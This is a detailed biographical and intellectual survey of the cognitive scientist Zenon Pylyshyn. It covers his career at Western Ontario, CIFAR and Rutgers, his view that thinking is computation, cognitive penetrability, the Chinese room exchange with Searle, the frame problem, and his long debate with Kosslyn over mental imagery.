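# Zenon Pylyshyn: career, collaborators and main ideas

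## Education, posts and honors

Zenon Walter Pylyshyn (25 August 1937 – 6 December 2022) was a Canadian cognitive scientist who taught for decades at the University of Western Ontario and later set up the Center for Cognitive Science at Rutgers University in New Jersey. He is known for a few ideas that he defended for most of his career. He held that thinking is literally computation, and he denied that people who form a mental image have anything like a picture in their heads. In his experimental work, he proposed that the visual system keeps track of a few objects at a time using pointers, which he called visual indexes. He and the philosopher Jerry Fodor also wrote a much-disputed attack on neural networks as a theory of the mind.

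Cognitive science is the joint study of the mind by psychology, computer science, linguistics, philosophy and neuroscience. *History of Cognitive Science* (2015) describes it as "a fairly loose coalition of largely independent disciplines". Much of the work concerns mental representations, which are inner states that stand for something and that mental processes can use. For example, someone who remembers that the keys are in the kitchen has such a state and uses it to decide where to look.

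Researchers disagree about the form these states take. On the symbolic view, the mind works on structured symbols according to rules, much as a computer program does. Connectionism models the mind as networks of simple units that learn by adjusting the strengths of their connections, and these networks need not contain anything that looks like a written rule. According to LibreTexts' *Cognitive Science or the Cognitive Sciences*, connectionists complained that the digital computer was a poor guide to how people process information. In 1986 David Rumelhart and James McClelland, two leaders of the movement, argued that people outdo computers at natural tasks because the brain's basic architecture suits those tasks better. Pylyshyn, who had come to the question from engineering, took the symbolic side.

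### From engineering to psychology

Pylyshyn knew no university graduates as a child in Montreal, according to Crestwood Cremation and Funeral's *Obituary of Zenon Walter Pylyshyn* (2022). His laboratory's page at the Rutgers Center for Cognitive Science lists a bachelor's degree in engineering physics from McGill University (1959), a master's in control systems from the University of Saskatchewan (1960) and a doctorate in experimental psychology, also from Saskatchewan (1963). Control systems engineering deals with devices, such as thermostats and autopilots, that measure and correct their own output.

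Pylyshyn's doctoral work applied information theory to human short-term memory. Claude Shannon had developed the theory in the 1940s to analyze communication channels such as telephone lines. It measures the information in a message by how many alternatives the message rules out. A message that picks one of *N* equally likely possibilities carries log₂ *N* bits, so a random binary digit carries one bit and a random decimal digit about 3.3.

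An experimenter can measure the length of a memorized list in bits or in items. Seven random decimal digits carry about 23 bits, while seven random binary digits carry only 7. If memory were limited by bits, a person who can just hold seven decimal digits should manage about 23 binary ones. People remember far fewer, as the psychologist George Miller pointed out in 1956, so the number of items matters too. Other psychologists, including W. R. Garner and Harold Hake, whose work Nizami reviews, had applied Shannon's measure to perception. Garner and Hake used it for judgments in which a person has to say which of several stimuli has just appeared. The experimenter calculates how many bits were transmitted from the stimulus to the answer.

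The entry *Zenon W. Pylyshyn* in Neurotree, an online family tree of researchers, lists his thesis title as "Temporal Factors in Short-Term Memory" and his adviser as Neil McKinnon Agnew. The title suggests an interest in timing, perhaps in how fast items arrive or how long people must remember them. His later biographies mention only the information theory.

### Western Ontario

After his doctorate, Pylyshyn held a fellowship from the Canada Council, a national funding body, and then joined the University of Western Ontario in London, Ontario, probably in 1966. That date comes from the obituary. Some biographical summaries put the fellowship in 1963–64 and the start of the job in 1964, but his official biography on the Rutgers site lists two years as a fellow, which is too long for a 1964 start after a 1963 doctorate. A version of Wikipedia's *Zenon Pylyshyn* from about 2013 dates the fellowship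 to 1964–66 and the first teaching post to three years after the PhD. That version was an unreviewed draft and would be weak evidence alone, but it drew on his curriculum vitae, and its dates agree with the obituary.

Pylyshyn worked in the departments of psychology and computer science at Western University, and listed both as his address on a 1978 conference paper, *What has language to do with perception*. In 1987, according to Wikipedia, he also became an honorary professor of philosophy and electrical engineering and director of the university's Centre for Cognitive Science. He supervised graduate students in all four departments. His colleagues in psychology included Allan Paivio, whose theory of mental imagery he criticized. The department lists both men on the university's *In Remembrance* page.

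Pylyshyn was a fellow at the MIT Center for Cognitive Science in 1978–79 and at the Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences at Stanford in 1979–80. *Computation and cognition*, a 1980 journal article, lists his Stanford address, and he reused its main title for his best-known book. Around the same time he chaired a panel on artificial intelligence funded by the US National Science Foundation. The panel's survey of the field was published in 1980 as part of the book *What Can Be Automated?* He held a Killam research fellowship in 1985–87.

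### The national program in artificial intelligence

From 1985 to 1994 Pylyshyn was national director of the program in artificial intelligence and robotics at the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, now known as CIFAR. According to CIFAR's *Our Story*, the institute opened in 1982, and the program, then called Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and Society, was its first. Over the following decade the program's members worked on computer vision and on knowledge representation, the problem of how to put what a system knows into a form it can reason with. In 1987 the program helped set up Precarn, a network that brought universities and companies together on applied research. CIFAR's anniversary timeline, *It's only impossible until it's not*, treats this as the start of the institute's effort to make Canada a center for AI.

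The program's most famous member was Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks. "I came to Canada in 1987 partly because CIFAR offered me a fellowship," he told Do (2025), in *Reach 2025*, a CIFAR profile. The anniversary timeline includes him in the first cohort in its 1983 entry, but Hinton's own date is more likely to be right. Before the move, he and Pylyshyn had appeared on the same panel at a Cognitive Science Society symposium, Collins, Rumelhart and colleagues' *Connectionism Versus Rules*. The symposium program lists Pylyshyn at Western Ontario and Hinton at Carnegie-Mellon University.

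Pylyshyn was directing the program when Hinton, a leading advocate of neural networks, joined it. A year later, Pylyshyn and Fodor published their case against neural networks. Hinton credits the institute with the offer, and neither he nor CIFAR mentions Pylyshyn in connection with it. As national director, Pylyshyn probably had some say over fellowships in the program, but how much he had in Hinton's is unknown.

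### The move to Rutgers

Short biographies, including the official one, usually give 1994 as the year Pylyshyn left Canada. The obituary gives the same year, but it is poor confirmation because its account of his career follows the official biography almost word for word.

Pylyshyn gave an earlier date on his Rutgers psychology department staff page, *Zenon Pylyshyn*, where he wrote that he joined the department in 1991. The provost and the dean of arts and sciences had asked him to establish a center for cognitive science, which he directed until 1997 before returning to full-time research. Its members pronounce the center's acronym, RuCCS, as "ruckus". The Rutgers Center for Cognitive Science's memorial entry for him, in *Emeritus Faculty*, reprints his statement, so it does not independently confirm his account.

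Pylyshyn probably arrived at Rutgers around 1991 rather than 1994. The National Science Foundation gave Rutgers $15,000, in a grant that began on 15 August 1991, toward a conference from 31 October to 2 November. The grant summary on the database Grantome places the conference at the "newly inaugurated" center, which dates the center's opening to about that year. Researchers from five disciplines were to discuss the mechanisms and systems of representation that underlie intelligence, a subject Pylyshyn had been writing about for more than a decade. The summary does not name him, but *In Memory of My Dear Friend and Collaborator* (2017), the memoir he wrote after Fodor's death, says that he moved from Canada to become the center's "founding director".

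So the evidence for 1991 is much stronger, for both the move and the center. There is probably a reason the official biography gives 1994. Pylyshyn's CIFAR post ended that year, and Neurotree lists one of his graduate students, William Schmidt, at Western from 1992 to 1994. Pylyshyn seems to have kept ties to Ontario for about three years after he started work in New Jersey, and the biography seems to date the move from the end of that overlap. His named chair at Rutgers, the Board of Governors Professorship of Cognitive Science, may also date from 1994, which would help to explain the confusion.

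The evidence favors Pylyshyn as founder and first director of the Rutgers center, although Princeton Alumni Weekly's memorial notice *Jerry A. Fodor* credits Fodor, who took his doctorate at Princeton, with founding it. Fodor had taught at Rutgers since 1988, and Pylyshyn wrote that Fodor persuaded him to come, so Fodor certainly had a part in it. But the notice gives the founding only half a sentence, while Pylyshyn specified who asked him to do the job and how long he ran the center. He published his account on Rutgers's website, and the university repeated it after his death.

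The center gave doctoral students research experience outside their main field and awarded them a certificate. Pylyshyn himself had worked across fields since his first years at Western.

### Honors and an after-dinner speech

In June 1990 the Canadian Psychological Association gave Pylyshyn its Donald O. Hebb Award, for distinguished contributions to psychology as a science. He had been a fellow of the association since 1984, and the American Association for Artificial Intelligence made him a fellow in 1994. The Royal Society of Canada elected him in 1998, according to his official biography. Wikipedia gives 1997, but the biography is the better authority.

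In 2004 Pylyshyn won the Jean Nicod Prize, a French award for work on the foundations of cognitive science. The winner gives a series of lectures in Paris and then publishes them. Pylyshyn lectured on 1–3 June about how vision connects the mind with things in the world, and the lectures became his book *Things and Places*.

"What the Mind's Eye Tells the Mind's Brain", Pylyshyn's 1973 critique of mental imagery, became a Citation Classic, a label for papers that other researchers cite unusually often. The notice in the weekly Current Contents (1983) is dated 18 October 1982.

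He was president of the Society for Philosophy and Psychology and of the Cognitive Science Society. In 1986 the Cognitive Science Society asked him to begin a tradition of after-dinner presidential addresses, and he gave a talk called "Spring and Fall Fashions in Cognitive Science". He described it as partly a serious plea for the view of the field that he felt had led to the society's creation, and partly stand-up comedy, with cartoons from the New Yorker and Gary Larson. Years later he put the talk on his website. He wrote that people kept coming up to him at parties who remembered the talk and not "the brilliant research I have done", and that some of them could perform parts of it better than he could.

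### Books

Pylyshyn published more than a hundred articles and chapters. His main books, as author or editor, are these:

- *Computation and Cognition* (1984)
- *Meaning and Cognitive Structure* (1986, editor)
- *The Robot's Dilemma* (1987, editor)
- *Computational Processes in Human Vision* (1988, editor)
- *Perspectives on the Computer Revolution* (1988, editor, with Liam Bannon)
- *The Robot's Dilemma Revisited* (1996, editor, with Kenneth Ford)
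- *Seeing and Visualizing* (2003)
- *Things and Places* (2007)
- *Minds Without Meanings* (2015, with Jerry Fodor)

His official biography dates *Seeing and Visualizing* to 2004, but the book won its category in the Association of American Publishers' awards for 2003.

### Students, and two events in his honor

By Wikipedia's count, Pylyshyn's curriculum vitae lists forty-six supervisions from 1969 to 2011. Seventeen of these were doctoral committees on which he served. In the other twenty-nine, he supervised eleven doctoral students, thirteen master's students and five postdoctoral fellows. Most of their projects dealt with visual attention and tracking, his main experimental subjects.

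Several of them built academic careers on related questions, not all in psychology. Michael Dawson, who finished at Western in 1986, became a professor of psychology at the University of Alberta. Roy Eagleson, who was at Western with Pylyshyn from 1985 to 1993, became a professor of electrical and computer engineering there. Lana Trick went to the psychology department at the University of Guelph, and Brian Fisher to the School of Interactive Arts and Technology at Simon Fraser University. Brian Scholl, from the Rutgers years, became a professor of psychology at Yale. Harry Haladjian, one of Pylyshyn's last doctoral students, was a postdoctoral researcher in Paris in 2016.

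Colleagues held a conference in Pylyshyn's honor at Guelph from 29 April to 1 May 2005. The resulting book, *Computation, Cognition, and Pylyshyn* (Dedrick and Trick 2009), includes essays by four of his former students (Dawson, Scholl, Trick and Richard Wright) and by others including the neuroscientist Melvyn Goodale and the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad. Pylyshyn wrote the opening chapter, on visual indexes. In his introduction, "So What's So Good about Pylyshyn?", Fodor wrote that classical cognitive science had got itself into "something of a pickle", mostly without noticing, and that Pylyshyn's recent work might "just possibly maybe" show the way out. Fodor was a friend and co-author of Pylyshyn's, so his praise is not neutral, but it is hedged enough to seem sincere.

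Rutgers marked Pylyshyn's retirement with ZenFest, a day of talks on 20 May 2016. According to the program published by the Rutgers Center for Cognitive Science, Scholl was in charge of the proceedings and gave the first lecture, followed by Haladjian and then Brian Keane of the Rutgers medical school. The afternoon had two panels, one with Dawson, Fisher and Trick, and the other with Eagleson and Jacquie Burkell, who taught information and media studies at Western. The program also listed two philosophers, Jonathan Cohen of the University of California, San Diego, and David Rosenthal of the City University of New York.

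## Thinking as literal computation

Psychologists had compared the mind to a computer since the 1950s. Pylyshyn went further in his 1980 article in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* and his 1984 book *Computation and Cognition*, arguing that people literally compute when they think, just as a pocket calculator does when it adds. He held that evidence could in principle prove this claim wrong.

Pylyshyn's argument starts from how people explain one another's behavior. In *What is Cognitive Science?*, a set of class notes from 1998, he used the audience at his own lecture as an example. They came because they believed there would be a talk in that room at that time. If they had heard that the speaker had not arrived, or that there was a bomb scare, they would have stayed away, however the news reached them. A phone call and a note on the door giving the same news have almost nothing physical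 in common, but they have the same effect because they mean the same thing.

People also act on beliefs about things that do not exist. King Arthur's knights searched for the Holy Grail because they believed in it, whether or not it existed. Philosophers have long asked how the content of a belief can affect what a person does if only physical things can be causes.

Pylyshyn answered that the brain stores beliefs as physical symbols, which have their effects because of their form. Suppose someone knows that John is married to either Mary or Susan, and then learns that he is not married to Susan. They can conclude that he is married to Mary. The inference has the form "P or Q; not Q; therefore P", and a machine can carry it out by matching the shapes of the symbols, without access to what P and Q stand for. If the first two statements are true, the third will be too. Computers routinely make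 inferences like this, so a purely physical system can behave in ways that depend on what its symbols represent. Whether the brain is such a system is a separate, empirical question.

In the 1980 article, Pylyshyn proposed that the hypothesis covers a natural domain of human functioning, roughly perceiving, reasoning and acting, that can be explained only in terms of symbols and algorithms (step-by-step procedures). Digestion and hair growth are outside this domain.

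### Three levels of explanation

Pylyshyn held that a full account of behavior needs at least three levels: the physical, the symbolic, and the level of knowledge and goals, which he also called semantic. On this view, all three are needed to fully explain why a student who reads a poster at noon walks into a lecture hall at four.

At the level of knowledge and goals, she came because she believed there was a talk at four and wanted to hear it. This explanation also predicts that she would have come if a friend had told her about the talk, and that she would have stayed away if she had learned it was cancelled.

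At the symbolic level, her mind stores the message in some code, and a procedure compares it with a code for the present time. If the poster gives the time as 16:00, she may need an extra step to convert it. A delay or mistake in that step is explained at this level, since her beliefs and goals are the same either way.

At the physical level, light from the poster reaches her eyes, neurons fire and muscles contract. If she has had a few drinks, she will react more slowly, and the explanation is biological.

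Pylyshyn made the same point with a calculator. If the printing is faint, the cause is electrical or mechanical. If the calculator takes longer to find the logarithm of a large number than of a small one, the reason is the procedure it follows. To prove that this procedure computes logarithms, a mathematician has to work at the semantic level, treating the calculator's states as standing for numbers. Some questions fall between symbols and physics. The last digit of an answer may be off by one because of the size of the calculator's storage registers, which can be the same in two calculators with quite different electronics.

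### Same answers, same steps

A program can give the same answers as a person but get them in a different way. Pylyshyn called such a program weakly equivalent to the person. A strongly equivalent program reaches the same answers by the same steps. He thought a theory of the mind had to aim for strong equivalence.

One way to add 47 and 38 is the column method that most schools teach. Seven and eight make fifteen, so you write 5 and carry 1. Four, three and the carried 1 make eight, so the answer is 85. Another method is to round 38 up to 40, add that to 47 to get 87, and subtract 2. Both methods give the same answer for every sum, so no one could tell them apart from the answers alone.

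Thinking aloud and response times can help show which method a person uses to add 47 and 38. Someone who rounds 38 to 40 first gets 87 and may mention it when thinking aloud, while the column method never produces that number. With the column method, 47 + 38 and 47 + 34 should take about equally long, because each needs one carry. For someone who rounds, 47 + 38 should be easier, because 38 is closer to a multiple of ten.

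Pylyshyn pointed to an experiment that the psychologist Saul Sternberg published in 1966. People memorized a few letters, such as G, A, F and T. They then saw a single letter and pressed one of two buttons to show whether it was in the set. Each extra letter in the set added about the same amount to the response time, which suggests that people check the letters one by one. The increase was the same for "yes" and "no" answers, as if people went through the whole set even after finding the letter, though none of them noticed doing any searching. If they had stopped at a match, a set of *n* letters would have taken (*n* + 1)/2 comparisons on average when the letter was there and *n* when it was not, so each extra letter would have added twice as much time to "no" answers as to "yes" answers.

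Pylyshyn admitted that disagreements about this result remained, and psychologists have built models that check all the letters at once and still produce the same pattern of times. So response times can rule out some procedures, but they don't always narrow the possibilities to one.

### Functional architecture and how to test for it

Two systems can take the same steps only if they have the same basic operations. Adding two digits might be a single operation in one machine and a long routine in another. Pylyshyn called the mind's fixed basic operations and resources its functional architecture. They are similar to what a programming language provides before anyone writes a program. Pylyshyn argued in 1980 that without independent evidence about the architecture, a theorist could keep adjusting a model until it fitted the experimental results, and the fit would explain very little.

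His test for architecture was cognitive penetrability. A process is cognitively penetrable if a person's beliefs or desires can change it in a way that makes sense given their content. Behavior that changes in this way comes at least partly from what the person knows, so it is poor evidence about how the mind is built. The knowledge is often tacit, meaning people use it without being able to state it.

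Pylyshyn explained the idea with an imaginary box that puts out electrical pulses. A double pulse usually comes just before a single one, but after two long-short pairs the order flips. An engineer could easily build a model that produced the same pattern, but would learn almost nothing about the box from it, because the box is sending English words in Morse code. A single pulse is *e*, a double pulse is *i*, and two long-short pairs make *c*, so the pattern comes from the spelling rule "i before e except after c". If the box sends German words instead, the pattern disappears, even though its wiring is the same.

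His real-life example was how readers interpret a pronoun. In "John gave the book to Fred because he finished reading it", most readers take "he" to be John. If they know that John had promised Fred the book as a reward for finishing it, they take "he" to be Fred. Their capacity to understand English is the same in both cases, and only their beliefs differ. Pylyshyn also used the test against the theory that mental images are laid out in space like pictures.

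The philosopher John Searle objected in 1980, in a side remark, that digestion is cognitively penetrable too, since the content of his beliefs could upset it. By that test, digestion would be classed with thinking. Pylyshyn's later wording of the test contains an answer, though he did not address it to Searle. Changing a person's beliefs has to alter the pattern "systematically and rationally". Bad news can give someone indigestion, but the indigestion does not follow from the news the way a new reading of "he" follows from a fact about John and Fred.

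Habits complicate the cognitive penetrability test. Fluent readers cannot help reading a familiar word, whatever they believe or want, even though they had to learn to read. Pylyshyn accepted that practice may add to the architecture, but then a process that belief doesn't affect need not be innate. The test is therefore better at ruling out explanations. If a pattern changes sensibly with belief, a fixed architecture alone cannot explain it.

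### The dispute over the Chinese room

Searle argued mainly against the claim that running the right program is enough for understanding. His paper appeared in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* in 1980, as did Pylyshyn's article. Harnad (2001), in *Minds, Machines and Searle 2*, recalled that Pylyshyn was an associate editor there in 1979, so Pylyshyn probably had some part in bringing Searle's paper to the journal.

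Searle imagined himself alone in a room, following a computer program for replying to Chinese characters that people slip under the door. He knows no Chinese, but his replies convince the people outside that he does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, his point was that if he does not understand Chinese by following the program, neither does a computer running it, because the computer has nothing that he lacks. Searle thought that understanding depends on what he called the causal powers of the brain.

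The journal printed 27 commentaries with the paper. In one of them, *The 'causal power' of machines* (1980), Pylyshyn described a thought experiment of his own, in which chips gradually replace a person's brain cells. Each chip gives the same outputs as the old cell for the same inputs, so the person would go on talking exactly as before. But if meaning depended on the material of the brain, Pylyshyn wrote, the person would at some point "stop meaning anything by it", and the words would become mere noises. He found this belief astonishing. The example is meant to show that meaning depends on how the parts of a system work together, whatever they are made of.

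Searle had compared meaning to lactation, saying both need the right biology. Pylyshyn replied that milk is a substance with a chemical definition, and asked whether Searle proposed to test for meaning by titrating brain tissue. He also argued that the right material cannot be what matters, because the man in the room has a human brain and still does not understand Chinese. This last argument is weak, because Searle could hold that brains can produce understanding without holding that every brain understands every language.

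Searle replied in the same issue that Pylyshyn had misstated his position. Searle said he had offered no proof that chips could not think, and that whether silicon could do what brain cells do was an empirical question. He claimed only that running a program is not enough by itself for understanding. If it were, water pipes arranged to run the same program would also have to understand Chinese, which he found preposterous.

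This reply shows that Searle did not think only living tissue could have a mind. But a person whose chips had the necessary causal powers would behave exactly like one whose chips lacked them, so it is hard to see what observation would settle his empirical question. Pylyshyn's example makes the material of the brain look unimportant, but it does not show that a program is sufficient for understanding. Philosophers have kept using similar cases, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions versions from 1984 and 1996.

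In his commentary, Pylyshyn conceded that a computer's symbols alone do not determine what they are about. When the computer has no contact with the world, people can read its symbols as numbers, letters or words as they please. He suggested that sensors, together with free interaction with the world, might leave very little choice about how to read them. Searle replied that even if the symbol for egg foo yung had some causal link to the dish, the man in the room would have no way of knowing it.

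In *Cohabitation*, a chapter of the 2009 book in Pylyshyn's honor, Harnad took a position between Pylyshyn's and Searle's. He thought Searle had shown that thinking cannot all be computation, though some of it still could be. He also thought the mind must combine symbols with sensory and motor processes. Pylyshyn's remarks about sensors were already a partial step toward this view.

### The frame problem

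A mind that reasons with symbols has to update its beliefs as things change. One difficulty is how a reasoning system can work out what an action leaves unchanged, or what is relevant to the action, without checking everything it knows. The computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named this the "frame problem" in 1969.

The best-known example is R1, a robot that the philosopher Daniel Dennett invented in *Cognitive Wheels*. R1's spare battery is on a wagon in a locked room with a time bomb. R1 works out that pulling the wagon from the room will bring the battery with it, and does so in time. But the bomb is on the wagon too. R1 knew that, but had not worked out that the bomb would come along. Its designers then build a robot that considers the side effects of its actions. The bomb goes off after this robot has proved that moving the wagon will not change the color of the walls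 and has just started another proof about the turning of the wagon's wheels. A third robot, which can tell relevant effects from irrelevant ones, blows up while going through the thousands of things it has decided to ignore.

In McCarthy and Hayes's logic, a programmer had to state separately what each action left unchanged. For example, moving the wagon does not repaint the walls or switch off the lamp. With 20 actions and 50 facts about the room, that could require nearly 1,000 statements (20 × 50) about what stays the same. Logicians have since found shorter ways to express this, and an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* described the technical problem as "more-or-less solved". Philosophers use the term "frame problem" more broadly. Better notation does not answer Fodor's question of how a robot's program could pick out the beliefs it ought to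 reconsider after a given action.

Pylyshyn edited two books on the frame problem but wrote only introductory pages for them. *The Robot's Dilemma* (1987) has eight chapters, including Dennett's story, and the contributors disagreed about nearly everything. Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, called his chapter "We've Been Framed: Or, Why AI Is Innocent of the Frame Problem". The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart called the problem "computationally insoluble" in their chapter's title. Hayes wrote about what the frame problem is and isn't, and Fodor also contributed.

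The sequel, *The Robots Dilemma Revisited*, came out in 1996. Kenneth Ford and Pylyshyn write in it that the chapters grew out of talks at a 1989 workshop on human and machine cognition, but that the contributors finished them some time later. Dennett wrote on producing the future by telling stories, and Leora Morgenstern on what was wrong with the existing solutions. Hayes and Ford wrote the epilogue with Neil M. Agnew, who was probably Pylyshyn's old thesis adviser.

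Pylyshyn's opening pages for the sequel are cautious. He wrote that he had most often heard that the problem has no general solution, only rough methods that work piecemeal in special circumstances. Perhaps people have no solution either and "simply get along as best we can". He was describing what others thought, and he never became known for a solution of his own.

### Other statements on artificial intelligence

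Pylyshyn had been arguing about AI in print since at least 1974, when the journal *Cognition* published *Minds, machines and phenomenology*, his reply to Hubert Dreyfus's book *What Computers Can't Do*. Dreyfus drew on phenomenology, the philosophical study of conscious experience, to argue that formal rules for manipulating symbols could not capture key features of human mental life.

Pylyshyn's later writing shows how much the two men disagreed. In his 1998 notes, he called it a major discovery of twentieth-century cognitive science that conscious inspection misses most of what goes on when people act intelligently. If he was right, a careful description of experience is weak evidence about what computers can't do. To his credit as an editor, he still gave the Dreyfus brothers a chapter in *The Robot's Dilemma*. Pylyshyn's essay "Complexity and the Study of Artificial and Human Intelligence"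 also appeared alongside work by Dreyfus and Searle in John Haugeland's anthology *Mind Design* (1981).

His AI panel's contribution to *What can be automated?* (1980) was more practical. The book reported on a large study of computer science and engineering, and a later National Academies Press volume recommended it as a thorough, if slightly outdated, technical survey.

No public statement by Pylyshyn on AI safety or large language models is known. The official biography on his website mentions neither subject, and he died six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

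## Mental images and the tracking of objects

Pylyshyn used the test of cognitive penetrability most often against the theory that people think by inspecting pictures in their heads. He had argued against that theory since "What the Mind's Eye Tells the Mind's Brain" (1973).

If mental images were pictures, the mind would need an inner viewer with something like eyes to see them, and we would then have to explain how that viewer sees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Imagery* treats this regress as the main worry behind Pylyshyn's 1973 paper. He suggested that an image is closer to a description, a structure of symbols that records what is where. Some AI programs of the time already represented simple arrangements of blocks this way.

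Pylyshyn accepted that people have the experience of imagining, but he thought they misread it. In his view, someone who imagines a beach is thinking about how a beach would look, and the experience reveals nothing about the form in which the brain stores that information.

Pylyshyn's colleague Allan Paivio thought that memory uses two codes, one for words and one for images. Paivio had people rate how easily nouns bring an image to mind. People remember nouns that score high, such as "cat", better than nouns that score low, such as "truth", even when nobody tells them to form images. Pylyshyn thought one kind of code was enough. Paivio's results don't settle the matter, since easily pictured words may be memorable for some other reason. Even if images do help memory, the results reveal little about what an image is.

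Pylyshyn's main opponent was Stephen Kosslyn, who started drafting a reply to the 1973 paper as a graduate student. Kosslyn (1983) recalled in *This Week's Citation Classic* that the paper was "music to the ears" of computer-minded psychologists, but he thought its argument was flawed, because a computer can store a picture as an array of points without anyone having to look at it. Two journals rejected the reply, which he wrote with James Pomerantz, before a third published it in 1977.

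Pylyshyn answered that an array is not really spatial. The cell in row 3, column 4 is next to the cell in row 3, column 5 only because a programmer chooses to treat them as neighbors. The program can jump from any cell to any other in a single step. A programmer can add a rule that it must pass through the cells in between, but then the explanation comes from the rule, not the array, and the same rule would work on a list of sentences. So either the image lies on a real surface in the brain, or calling it spatial is a metaphor.

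### Scanning an imagined map

The best-known evidence for inner pictures comes from Kosslyn, Reiser and Ball's *Visual Images Preserve Metric Spatial Information* (1978). Eleven students memorized a map of an invented island with seven landmarks, including a hut, a well and a lake. They redrew it from memory until every landmark was within 0.64 cm of its true position. The seven landmarks formed 21 pairs, each a different distance apart.

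Each student then pictured the map and focused on one landmark. A recording named a second object, and if it was on the map, the student imagined a black speck flying straight to it and pressed a button when the speck arrived. The average times rose with distance in nearly a straight line, with a correlation of .97.

Two more groups of eleven did versions of the task without the speck. One group only had to say, as fast as possible, whether the second object was on the map. Their times barely correlated with distance (.09). The other group zoomed in on the first landmark until the rest of the map was out of view, and had to "see" the second one before answering. Nobody told them to scan, but the correlation was .89. Kosslyn and colleagues concluded that images preserve distances much as perception does.

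Pylyshyn explained the main result by tacit knowledge. People know that looking across a larger distance takes longer, so they take longer when asked to imagine doing it. In *Mental imagery*, Pylyshyn (2002) compared this to imagining a performance of the Minute Waltz. If your imagined performance lasted ten seconds, you obviously wouldn't have done what you were asked.

This explanation requires only that the students knew what looking at a map is like. They didn't have to cheat or guess what the experiment was testing, and none of those in the main experiment had guessed it.

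To test the idea, Pylyshyn and Liam Bannon showed people a real map with a light at each landmark. Whenever one light came on, another went off. People then imagined the map and pressed a button when they could "see" the next light. The time between presses was unrelated to the distance between landmarks. In another version, people focused on one landmark, moved to a second, and gave the compass direction from the second back to the first. This required attending to the second landmark, but distance again made no difference.

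According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, other researchers found that people took longer to scan a distance marked as 80 miles than one marked as 20 miles, even though both were the same length on the map.

Kosslyn replied that nobody had claimed people always scan their images. People do not always scan real pictures either, because they notice some things at once. This is a fair point. The experiment with the lights weakens the scanning times as evidence for an inner picture, but does not rule one out. If people can cross an image at any speed they like, or skip the crossing, the times depend on what they are trying to do. The students who zoomed in are harder for Pylyshyn to explain, because nobody asked them to imagine a journey.

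Later studies found closer parallels between imagining and seeing. Borst and Kosslyn (2008) reported that people's scanning rates on visible displays were highly correlated with their rates on mental images. Pylyshyn's theory can explain this too, since people who scan slowly may know that they do. But it is hard to think of any similarity between seeing and imagining that the theory could not explain, which makes it difficult to test.

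Tacit knowledge also does not explain everything. In a 1971 experiment, Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed people two drawings of solid shapes and asked whether the shapes were the same. The time people needed rose steadily with the angle between the two, as if they were turning one of them in their minds. In 1981 Pylyshyn argued that instructions and beliefs could change both scanning and rotation. By 2002 he thought that rotation was probably not cognitively penetrable, and attributed the pattern to how much of a shape people can process at once. He pointed out that people look back and forth between the two drawings to compare parts, which you would not expect if they were turning a whole shape.

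### Evidence from the brain

In the 1990s the debate turned to evidence from brain scans. Early visual cortex, at the back of the head, is laid out like a distorted map of the retina, with neighboring points on the retina projecting to neighboring points in the cortex. Kosslyn's group found activity there when people formed mental images. In a 1995 experiment, the activity was toward the back of the region when people formed small images and farther forward when they formed large ones, as it is when people see small and large objects. The group also reported that disrupting the area impaired imagery. Kosslyn, Thompson and Ganis (2002) said that knowledge about the brain was crucial to settling the debate and complained that it was unclear what sort of theory Pylyshyn was offering.

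Pylyshyn replied that the larger images had activated a different area of cortex, not a larger one, as the picture theory required. On that theory, people are slow to find details in a small image because the details are crowded together on the inner display, but a change in the location of the brain activity does not explain why they are slow.

He gave several other reasons in an entry for *The Oxford Companion to the Mind*, also called *Mental Imagery*. The map in visual cortex is flat and covers only what is in front of the eyes, but people can imagine depth and what is behind them. Mental images are also hard to reinterpret. If someone draws a parallelogram with an identical one directly below it, then joins each corner of the top one to the matching corner of the bottom one, the drawing immediately looks like a wire-frame cube and flips between two orientations. Pylyshyn argued that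 this does not happen when people only imagine the figure.

The philosopher Peter Slezak tested this with unfamiliar shapes that look like something else after a quarter turn. None of his subjects could recognize the new figure by turning the shape in their heads, but they saw it when they drew the shape from memory and turned the paper. Mary Peterson, however, found that 30 to 65 percent of people could give new meanings to the parts of some ambiguous figures they were imagining. Pylyshyn suspected that they were guessing from the parts.

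Evidence from patients with brain damage is another problem for the picture theory. Some people who are blind because of damage to visual cortex can still form mental images. Kosslyn answered that seeing and imagining share only about two-thirds of their brain areas, so damage can impair one and spare the other. That explanation works for many patients, but it is less convincing when the damaged area is the one that is supposed to hold the picture.

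Pylyshyn was right that activity in visual cortex does not show what form images take. The disruption results are stronger evidence because they suggest that the area contributes to imagery, but its contribution need not depend on its map-like layout. Pylyshyn's own position was mostly negative. He defended what he called the null hypothesis, that images have the same form as other thoughts and differ only in subject matter. He admitted that in his "heart of hearts" he did not believe it, but he thought nobody had yet correctly said what the difference was.

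The debate remains unresolved, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy called it "notoriously irreconcilable". Some recent work looks at people with aphantasia, who cannot form visual images at will. In 2025 a team that included the neuroscientist Joel Pearson reported that activity in these people's early visual cortex still carried information about what they were trying to imagine. This suggests that information in that area is not enough to produce the experience of a picture, but it does not show what form the information takes.

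### Is early vision closed to beliefs?

Pylyshyn thought that seeing, unlike imagining, includes a stage that beliefs cannot affect. He argued for this in 1999, and a draft is on the Rutgers website as *Cognitive Impenetrability of Vision*. He called this stage early vision, and it turns light at the eyes into shapes and surfaces. He held that what a person knows can affect where they look before this stage and what they take the object to be after it.

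Pylyshyn used the Müller-Lyer illusion to illustrate his claim that beliefs cannot change early vision. Two lines of equal length have arrowheads at their ends, pointing outward on one line and inward on the other. The line with the inward-pointing heads looks longer, even after you have measured both. He also used this claim to argue against the view that mental images form inside early vision. If they did, beliefs should not be able to change them, but people can imagine a line at any length they like.

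Attention is probably the most serious difficulty for this claim. Stanley Coren and Clare Porac found in 1983 that attention alone could create, remove or reverse the Müller-Lyer illusion. People's beliefs can guide what they attend to, so belief seems to affect the illusion. Pylyshyn answered that attention acts before early vision, much as turning your head does, and so changes the input to early vision but not the process itself.

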